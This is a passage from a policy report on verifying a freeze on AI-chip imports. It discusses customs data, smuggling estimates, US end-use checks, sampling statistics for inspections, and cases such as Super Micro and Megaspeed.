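Customs officers classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of codes that nearly all trading countries use. The codes identify a product's type but not its model. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, for processors and controllers, as a proxy for AI chips, and 847180, for certain computer equipment, as a proxy for servers. Imports in 2023 were US$304 billion under 854231 and US$35 billion under 847180. But 854231 also covers the cheap controller in a washing machine. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that heading 8471, which includes 847180, covers both laptops and AI servers.

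Customs officers classify a finished machine rather than the chips inside it, so those chips don't appear in the chip figures at all. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States should be importing about 15 per cent of the world's chip production, but it reports only 3 per cent of world chip imports.

Price and weight can help an officer identify AI servers if the declaration is honest. At the October 2026 price in mainland China, a packed H200 server is worth more than US$5,000 a kilogram, while a two-kilogram laptop priced at US$1,000 is worth US$500 a kilogram. An officer who noticed the difference would have good reason to open the crate.

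Some declarations also describe the goods in words, and a few name the chip. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit, found 50 such shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about US$13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. American prosecutors allege that a single scheme involving Super Micro servers was worth US$2.5 billion, nearly 200 times as much as the 50 shipments. Searching for model names finds importers who were careless or thought they had nothing to hide, but it misses chips declared as something else, and CNAS reports that smugglers have labelled shipments as tea or toys.

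Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal signs of smuggling that neither country's records show alone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the pattern consistent with smuggling worth more than US$3 billion. Selling chips restricted by the United States is legal in China, so importers there had less to fear from declaring the servers than exporters in Malaysia did.

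Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, though. Countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so a Malaysian-built server that travels through Singapore can appear in one set of figures and not the other. Inspectors can use the comparison to decide which route to examine, but they would still need serial numbers or shipping papers to identify a chip.

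### Airports, free zones and re-export

Even at US$10 a kilogram, flying a packed server costs about US$1,700, which is less than 0.2 per cent of its October price in China. Adding another country to the journey therefore hardly affects the profit, and inspectors who watched one route closely might push the trade on to another. Moving a tank by a longer route was slow and expensive, although the North seems to have thought it worth building new railway lines.

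A free zone is an area, usually near a port or airport, where traders can store, repack and reship goods without formally importing them. A server can spend weeks in one without appearing in the host country's import figures. If a freeze covered only formal imports, inspectors could correctly report that no chips had entered the country while thousands sat in a free-zone warehouse. If it covered every arrival, inspectors would also have to record cargo that was only changing planes.

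An importer can also bring chips into one country lawfully and then re-export them to another that is under a freeze. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said in March 2025 that Washington wanted him to make sure Nvidia servers did not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025). That month Taiwan exported US$1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, up from US$402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, and the trade figures cannot show which servers stayed in them.

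A government could still usefully pass a law requiring all AI servers to enter through a single airport. Honest importers would be easy to count, and a server found in the country without that airport's stamp would be evidence of a breach, however it had arrived. But inspectors would have to find the server first, so the airport would work as a registration office and most inspections would have to happen in data centres.

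### One company's factories

Far fewer places make AI chips than import them. OEC counts 218 countries and territories that imported processors in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks three critical components of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes two of them, the advanced logic wafers and the CoWoS packaging, mostly in Taiwan. The third, high-bandwidth memory, comes from a few suppliers.

Inspectors could therefore watch the exits of a few packaging plants, much as the Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk. They would record each chip's serial number before it left, so they would not need to recognise a chip in a briefcase. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, or about 16,000 a day, which is a lot to record by hand but not with automatic scanners. Taiwan would have to agree, and China, which claims the island, might object to an international body making an agreement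 with Taiwan's government.

A factory count gives inspectors a complete list of chips to look for, but not their locations. At Votkinsk, inspectors were looking for a missile that nobody was allowed to make, so finding one would have proved a violation. Making an H200 is legal, and the violation happens when somebody takes it into a country under a freeze.

Inspectors could subtract the chips they had confirmed elsewhere from the total number made. The remainder would be the most that could have entered the frozen country. Epoch expects Nvidia's 2026 output to have the computing power of 23 million H100s. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of that, they would be missing the equivalent of 230,000 H100s, more than twice the 100,000 chips in the invented country at the start of this report. Subtraction would only work with very good records from data centres all over the world.

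American officials have tried to use the concentration of manufacturing differently, by making factories check their customers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries, which make chips for other companies, and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless the firms can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the designer. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome this presumption.

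Past production shows how much depends on the factory knowing its customer. TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese companies' AI efforts, sometimes in violation of American rules, according to *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A guard at the plant could have counted every die correctly without learning that a customer was acting for someone else.

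### How many chips have been smuggled

CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but said the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large quantities from server makers or chip companies and sending some of them on. CNAS ran the simulation many times with different plausible values for inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders.

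They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, which roughly fits the main estimate. But the researchers called the data patchy and likely unreliable, and sellers can easily advertise chips they do not have.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch used two methods. The first added up chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing outside China, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each might handle, then added an allowance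 for buyers who import for themselves, which gave 700,000.

The allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of that. Prosecutors have not proved most of the allegations in court. If either of the two large cases turned out to be much smaller than alleged, the result of Epoch's first calculation would fall sharply.

The detection rate matters even more. Epoch thinks that authorities and reporters have found about 25 per cent of smuggled chips, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent (a note in the same study gives the upper figure as 60). If 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, the smuggled total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch based its middle value partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate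 fraud, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect.

Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, which also published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, made a third estimate by projecting the CNAS figure for 2024 forward. Epoch compares the three estimates as follows, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
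| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Part of the gap between the headline numbers exists because CNAS counted chips in one year, while Epoch counted computing power over two. The rest comes largely from different assumptions about which chips smugglers were moving. For 2024, Epoch assumes fewer old A100s than CNAS did. For 2025, it assumes more of Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s than ChinaTalk did, and each of those counts as more than one H100. Epoch could also use evidence from the Super Micro indictment, which prosecutors brought after CNAS published.

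The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took much of its seller model from CNAS, including the number of sellers in 2024. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

Researchers disagree on whether the known cases set a minimum. In an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says they do. Epoch calls its total of known cases neither a floor nor a ceiling, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, although it is almost certain that the real figure is higher. Epoch's caution seems right for a verification report, which would have to separate chips that inspectors had seen in China from chips that were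 merely missing elsewhere.

Even the low end, 190,000 chips, would be a large violation of a freeze on imports, and American officials did not prevent it despite having the power to investigate, fine and prosecute. But violations this large also leave traces. Investigators obtained invoices, found sellers willing to talk and discovered that servers were missing, although in some cases only after the chips had gone.

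### What would get past a perfectly guarded border

Even if inspectors had kept every foreign AI chip out of China throughout 2026, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would still have added substantial computing power. Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips during the year, equivalent on paper to 880,000 H100s. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled in the previous two years, but less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia was expected to produce. Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

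Estimates of Chinese production differ a lot. After the January 2026 rule on H200s, IFP calculated that the United States might allow exports of up to a million chips, which would provide about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year. This implies Chinese production of only about 250,000 H100-equivalents. If inspectors found 500,000 in new Chinese data centres, they might conclude from IFP's figure that somebody had broken the freeze, and from Epoch's higher figure that China could have made them all itself.

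Foreign parts may explain some of the difference. Epoch's total for 2026 includes about 430,000 Ascend chips with memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and another 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. These chips make up a third of Huawei's production. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

A freeze on finished AI chips alone would let Huawei keep importing memory and assembling chips at home. The Geneva agreement banned unassembled weapon parts to prevent a similar workaround. A freeze that also covered memory and logic dies would slow Huawei down considerably, but inspectors would have to look for parts even smaller than the chips, and no border inspection could remove the parts Huawei already had.

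Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an IFP estimate that renting could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes these chips because renting them was generally legal and they never entered China.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models home. A customs officer who searched their luggage on the way back would have found the drives but no AI chips, and could have truthfully reported that they had complied with an import freeze.

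The November 2026 rule covers some of this trade, including cases where a company from a third country rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company. An inspector would need to see contracts as well as the data centre's customer list to detect such an arrangement. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, so someone may also have to check what the chips are used for. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain licences. The Legal 500 notes that BIS has not said what will happen to those that apply but have no licence by the deadline.

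## Visits to the buyer: end-use checks from 2004 to 2026

To find out whether a chip is still with its lawful buyer, an inspector can go to the buyer's address and ask to see it. American officials call such visits end-use checks. They were making them long before AI chips existed, to inspect computers, machine tools and other civilian goods that an army could also use.

BIS carries out two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, an officer visits the buyer before anything ships to find out whether the company is reliable. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits afterwards, asks to see the goods and compares them with the export papers. Export control officers, BIS staff who work from American embassies and consulates, make most of these visits.

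### Why the host has to agree

An export control officer has no police powers abroad. She cannot enter a warehouse in Malaysia unless the owner lets her in, and the Malaysian government could forbid the visit or send its own officials along. The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks in Singapore but said his government is not there to enforce other countries' export controls.

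A buyer who refuses a visit may suffer for it later, because BIS can turn down its supplier's next licence application. Sellers can also press buyers to cooperate. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises suppliers and data-centre operators to write audit rights and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks into their contracts.

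The host country has to consent to each end-use check, so it can grant the easy requests and delay the awkward ones. Under a negotiated freeze, it would consent to inspections when it signed the agreement.

### China's promise of 2004 and the deadlines of 2022

US end-use checks in China began after President Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998. When the US Department of Commerce announced that it had completed its 100th check, Commerce Secretary Norman Mineta called this a good sign of cooperation. Yet by April 2004, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been complaining for years that China was not cooperating. These accounts could both be true, because a count of completed checks leaves out requests that went unanswered.

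That month the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters that set out procedures for visits and a way to discuss disputes. Under Secretary Kenneth Juster told reporters that BIS's teams were visiting more routinely by October (*China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004). Two years later the two governments reviewed the understanding, and BIS (2006) announced that both still regarded its full implementation as essential, which suggests that it was not yet fully implemented. A BIS source told the trade newsletter WTTL that the understanding was working well to reduce the backlog of requests, but would not say how many were still pending.

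Under a policy introduced in October 2022, BIS adds a company to its Unverified List if the host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, as WTTL (2022) reported. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that company. If the government still does not cooperate, BIS can move the company to the Entity List after a further 60-day process, and the company then needs licences that BIS will probably refuse.

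BIS issued the policy on the same day as its first controls on AI chips and added 31 parties to the Unverified List. All of them were in China, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* (2022), and they included the memory-chip maker YMTC (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). For companies already on the list, the second 60 days began immediately.

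The inspectors in Korea and Indochina had no such power. When the base commander at Uiju refused to show his flight log, or South Vietnam kept a mobile team waiting for 97 days, any penalty depended on a divided commission or its divided sponsors. BIS can act alone when a check is refused, but the penalty falls on a company that may have done nothing wrong. The law firm Paul Hastings objected that BIS could now list a foreign firm purely because of its government's behaviour, and that the firm would struggle to challenge the decision because the relevant facts might lie outside its control. BIS could answer that it cannot tell an innocent company from a guilty one without a visit, and that a company eager for American goods has a strong reason to press its own government to allow one.

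The pressure seems to have worked at first. In December 2022 BIS removed 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing checks on them, and it removed another 27 in August 2023. It also moved nine Russian companies from the list to the Entity List in December 2022 because Russia was preventing checks.

Even so, the two deadlines add up to 120 days, and a lorry can remove a rack of servers in an afternoon. If BIS only gets its visit in the fourth month, it may learn where the servers are, but not whether they were there when it requested the visit.

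The decision to license H200s for China has made the old problem more pressing. Sellers must now identify the chips' downstream users and prevent unauthorised remote access, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, consider it "structurally very difficult" to verify how anyone uses a chip inside China. They also warn that tighter monitoring can raise a country's counterintelligence concerns and push its companies towards domestic chips. The UN Command had the same counterintelligence concerns in 1954, when Polish and Czechoslovak officers were inspecting its docks.

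### 1,840 visits for everything America controls

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a licence was granted, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers did about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 1,600.

These figures cover every kind of controlled item, from aircraft parts to chemicals, and BIS does not give a separate number for AI chips. Grunewald thinks BIS probably makes very few routine checks on them (*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*). He also notes that one export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That territory includes Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singled out as diversion risks. In China, BIS's enforcement department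 had two people in 2023, according to *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023).

Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for the 2026 fiscal year and set aside several million dollars for enforcement on semiconductors. BIS describes a major increase in its enforcement staff during 2026, so Southeast Asia may soon have more than one officer. The Trump administration has asked for US$450 million for 2027, though Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its workload.

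A check can contribute to a prosecution. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with using a California company, ALX Solutions, to send AI chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Morrison Foerster lists several warning signs from the complaint, including a BIS end-use check in Singapore that the company failed.

### Inside a data centre

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has declared 8,000 H200s in 1,000 servers, and two BIS officers want to check whether all the chips are there. Avellar and Grunewald describe how such an inspection could work.

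The company first hands over the export licence, its statement of what the chips are for, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving logs. It also names the people who will meet the officers and supplies their credentials. The inventory matters most, because the officers cannot notice that a chip is missing unless they know it should be there. Even without serial numbers, a rough total would be some use. If the company reported far more than 2,000 chips but the building had room for only 2,000, the officers would know that something was wrong.

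Asking for all this just before a visit warns the company. BIS could avoid that by having an up-to-date inventory on file, but its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep one. Only data centres with a special status that lets them receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

On the day of the visit, the officers check their hosts' identities against the list and choose a random sample of chips. They find each chip in its rack, read its serial number and check the label for signs of tampering. They should also check that the equipment works. The best test is attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity cryptographically. This takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation as confirmation. The officers then photograph the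 equipment, with the time and place embedded in each picture, and write their report.

### How many chips to check

The officers can work out how large a sample they need. Call the share of chips that are missing f. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is in its place is then 1 − f, and the chance that all of n chosen chips are in place is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability P of finding at least one gap is whatever remains:

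P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, f is 0.05, and the probability that 59 checks will find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 per cent. In the Malaysian data centre, 5 per cent would be 400 chips. With the same share missing, 59 checks would work about as well at a site with 800,000 chips as at one with 8,000.

If the company has filled 90 per cent of the gaps with replicas good enough to pass inspection, only 40 of the 400 missing chips leave a visible gap. The share of chips visibly missing falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the same 59 checks have only about a 26 per cent chance of finding a gap.

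| Share of chips with a visible gap | Chance that 59 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The officers could restore their odds by checking 598 chips, but it would be easier to require cryptographic attestation from every chip in the sample. A replica that does not work cannot answer a cryptographic challenge, so the officers would detect any of the 360 replicas they sampled, and 59 checks would again be enough.

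How the officers choose the sample matters as much as its size. Chips usually disappear in whole servers, eight at a time. If the officers open eight servers and read all 64 serial numbers, they have made only eight independent checks, and their chance of detecting that 5 per cent of the chips are missing falls to about 34 per cent. Checking one chip in each of 59 servers would work far better.

Finding a gap does not prove smuggling. At the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year because of faults. If the Malaysian company had sent away a year's worth of failed chips and forgotten to update its inventory, 59 checks would find at least one of these innocent gaps about 23 per cent of the time, almost as often as they would expose the well-hidden theft.

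Schneider and colleagues proposed sampling on a much larger scale. Sellers would register every controlled chip with BIS and report resales and losses, and inspectors would check randomly chosen chips wherever they were. They estimated that with 5,000 inspections a year, BIS could be more than 90 per cent confident that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer, at a cost of less than US$5 million. The formula broadly supports this estimate, since a sample of 5,000 has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip if about one in 2,200 is missing. Among the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, that would be about 2,700 chips, roughly the scale of smuggling they were worried about. But the result depends on inspectors being able to reach every chip selected and recognise replicas.

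Inspectors under a freeze would have to reverse the method, picking racks at random and checking whether each chip in them was on the list of chips in the country when the freeze began. The formula still works, with f as the share of the site's chips that are not on the list.

### The replicas in the Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send China about US$2.5 billion worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and the group sent them on to China.

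Prosecutors allege that the buyer kept thousands of dummy servers to show visitors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026). The servers were supposedly waiting for installation at local customers' sites. Avellar and Grunewald write that they were non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. They add that, according to the indictment, one of the defendants attended an inspection posing as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

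Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (ServerNews, 2026) lists the counts as conspiracy to evade export controls, smuggling, deceiving the American authorities and obstruction of justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not yet appeared before a judge. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in August that its current managers had known nothing of the scheme and that it was helping the investigation.

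Sun's plea supports the prosecutors' account of his own part, but no jury has yet decided the case against the other two. If the account is right, the inspectors had gone to the correct address and could have matched many serial numbers without learning anything. The cover story also explained why nothing was switched on. An inspector could reasonably expect a server in a data centre to be running, but one waiting for a customer sits in a box, and a boxed chip cannot perform attestation. Inspectors would therefore need the right to unpack a few servers they choose themselves and plug them in.

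### Video calls and returned chips

Visiting a data centre takes time and money, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider ways to check chips without going there.

Inspectors can watch the site by video. The company can install fixed cameras, as UN inspectors did at Iraqi missile-engine test stands and as the International Atomic Energy Agency does around nuclear material. Or an employee can carry a camera through the building while the inspector tells them where to turn, which rack to open, and what code to hold up on a piece of paper. Unpredictable instructions make it harder for the company to play a recording. To guard against AI-generated footage, the camera can sign its pictures with a key stored in its hardware, and each fixed camera can stand within view of another that would film anyone interfering with it.

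These precautions help show that the pictures are real, but a real picture of a good replica would still mislead the inspector, who can't pick up the server or examine the edge of a label. Video suits a follow-up check better than a first one, because an inspector who has already tested the chips in person can use it to see whether anything has moved.

The other method is the random return request described earlier, which gives the owner a day or two to deliver a chip to an American embassy or consulate. BIS would choose the chips from a chip registry, a central record of each chip's serial number and owner. A late or missing chip would prompt an investigation or a visit. BIS could lend replacements to keep the owner's servers running. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already swap out failed chips. Embassies would have to adapt more, since they would need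 secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped serial number or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

| | Visit in person | Video inspection | Request to return a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can examine by hand | Anything in the building, if the host allows it | Nothing | Only the chips that arrive |
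| What could mislead the inspector | Replicas and people posing as staff | Replicas and faked pictures | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| What the host has to do | Let the inspectors in | Install cameras or walk round with one | Remove the chip and send it off |
| Avellar and Grunewald's rating | High | Medium | High |

A returned chip is easier to test thoroughly, because embassy staff can take their time and use their own equipment. The owner also doesn't know which chip BIS will ask for, so keeping a few good chips to show visitors would not be enough. But the sampling formula still applies, and BIS would have to call in 59 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 5 per cent had gone. The deadline also gives less protection near a border. A chip in Singapore could be back in Johor, just across the bridge in Malaysia, well within 24 hours.

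### What the visits to Megaspeed settled

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was called 7Road International until 2023. It then became one of Asia's biggest buyers of Nvidia chips. Its assets rose from US$33 million to US$3 billion in a year, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), yet its 2024 accounts show that it spent less than US$1 million in cash on investing activities. This is not proof of anything, because a company can acquire expensive servers on credit or under a lease, but it would have given an inspector reason to ask who was paying.

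The Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation, into possible false declarations about server purchases. They did not know that the Americans were interested in Megaspeed until BIS came to carry out a post-shipment verification on 24 June, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Megaspeed accepted the check voluntarily. Its chief executive, Alice Huang, was present, and the police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport.

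Neither the Singapore statement nor Mint's account of the American statement describes what the BIS officers found. The ministry explains that the servers under investigation had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Officers at the company's Singapore office could therefore have examined its papers and questioned its managers, but would have had to go to Malaysia to look for the servers.

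Nvidia sent its own staff to several Megaspeed sites and said in October 2025 that they had found a small commercial cloud business of a kind American rules allowed. When AFP's reporters visited in November 2026, they found the Singapore office locked and nobody in a subsidiary's Johor office, according to The Citizen's *Spies and silicon chips* (2026). Megaspeed had by then been under investigation for 21 months, so the empty offices are very weak evidence of what was in its data centres in 2025.

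Investigators wanted to know whether Megaspeed had sent chips on to China, and a complete count of its chips in Malaysia would have helped answer that. They also suspected that Chinese companies were using chips that had stayed in Southeast Asia. A count could not have settled this, because every server would have been where the papers said. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* points out that renting computing power to Chinese technology companies was still legal at the time. An inspector in 2025 could therefore have confirmed the chips' serial numbers, read the customer list and found no violation.

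On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List because of the risk that they would divert chips. American authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation but has not disclosed any charges, and Megaspeed says its business was lawful. In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

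Singapore blames part of the delay on missing records. To find out whether the servers had left Malaysia, the police needed information from the country that supplied them and from the places they might have gone. The ministry says that Super Micro gave only limited cooperation and that the American authorities gave little help despite repeated requests starting in July 2025. Singapore and the United States had no joint office for comparing their records like the one the UN had for Iraq's imports. Wong said in The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the two countries were now working on a mechanism that would let the Americans do their own enforcement.

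### Should private auditors make the visits?

Since BIS has so few officers, Grunewald proposes giving much of the work to private companies. An importer of AI chips would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. The auditor would make random visits to the importer's data centres, count the servers, examine a few closely and report any sign of a violation to BIS. In return, BIS could let the importer receive chips that would otherwise need a licence. Accounting firms, inspection companies that already test goods around the world, chip manufacturers and new specialists could all apply for the work.

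Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of any particular chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about US$2.5 million a year per million chips. Covering Nvidia's expected output in 2026 would take almost 5,000 visits a year and cost about US$15 million annually. That is more than two and a half times as many checks as BIS now makes on all controlled goods.

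The budget works out at about US$3,000 a visit, which seems low if the auditor has to fly to Johor and attest 59 chips. Grunewald treats it as an upper bound because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, the importer could easily afford it, since it would be about US$25 per chip each year and he values the chips at roughly US$50,000 each.

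The harder problem is that the importer also chooses the auditor, so a firm that reports too many discrepancies may lose the client to a less strict competitor. As safeguards, Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit auditors, approve their plans in advance and penalise any that do not carry them out. These measures would catch an auditor who skipped a visit, but not necessarily one who made every visit and asked few questions. A manufacturer acting as auditor would also have a conflict of interest, because it could lose a customer by filing a damaging report.

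Super Micro's history gives some support to both sides. Its accounting firm, Ernst & Young, resigned in 2024 over concerns about the company's internal controls (Jacobs, *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*), so a private auditor can be willing to give up a large client. But the resignation did not stop the trade that prosecutors describe, and accountants checking a company's books do not look for replica servers in a warehouse abroad.

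BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund of importers' fees. Economists tried something similar with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid the auditors centrally and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution.

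Changing who pays for an inspection would not guarantee the auditor access. A Malaysian data centre might admit a commercial inspection company more readily than an American official, because it already deals with such companies over safety and insurance. In China, the auditor could be worse off than the official. The auditor would be collecting information for a foreign government without the protection of an embassy post, and the 2004 understanding covers visits that the two governments arrange. If Beijing turned the auditor away, BIS could withhold the importer's next shipment, but it would learn nothing more about the chips already delivered.

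BIS would also have to repeat some of the audits itself, or auditors could file careless reports with little risk of being caught. Grunewald thinks a team of 6 to 14 people could run the programme, though he is very unsure of the figure. If BIS rechecked one audit in twenty, it would make about 250 more visits a year, an increase of roughly 14 per cent over the number of checks it made in 2025.

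## What customs services in China and Southeast Asia have checked since 2025

A country's customs officers can open crates at the border without anyone's permission and seize what they find. Since 2025, China has used these powers to limit imports of Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell. Malaysia now requires permits for AI chips that leave the country, and Singapore has prosecuted traders for lying to the companies that supplied them with servers.

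### China turns away chips that America allows

The first chip China turned away was the H20, a weaker model Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. The United States blocked it in 2025, then allowed it again, but China effectively halted sales around August, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which cites Reuters. Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China were "essentially nil" in the quarter that ended in October, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). The software company VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call puts H20 sales at about US$50 million and attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China.

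In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip made for the Chinese market. In October the newspaper reported that teams of customs officers were checking semiconductor shipments at major ports. They first looked for the two China-specific chips, and later also for more powerful chips smuggled in violation of US export rules.

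In January 2026, the same week that the US government formally cleared the H200 for export, Chinese customs told the agents who handle import paperwork that the chip could not enter China. Officials also called in technology companies and warned them not to buy it unless necessary. One of TradingPedia's sources described the instruction as "basically a ban for now". The Chinese government did not give a reason or say whether the ban covered existing orders. Officials were still discussing an exception for university research.

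The policy seemed to have changed by March. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026), citing Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, reported that China had approved imports, though in practice it approved few. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the news site The Information reported in July that companies could buy limited quantities to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and that Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips first for running the models. The first case-by-case deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August.

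At the start of December 2026, Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports of the H200, and Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price of over US$35 billion, but China's customs officers could turn those away too.

### Why so few of the licensed chips arrived

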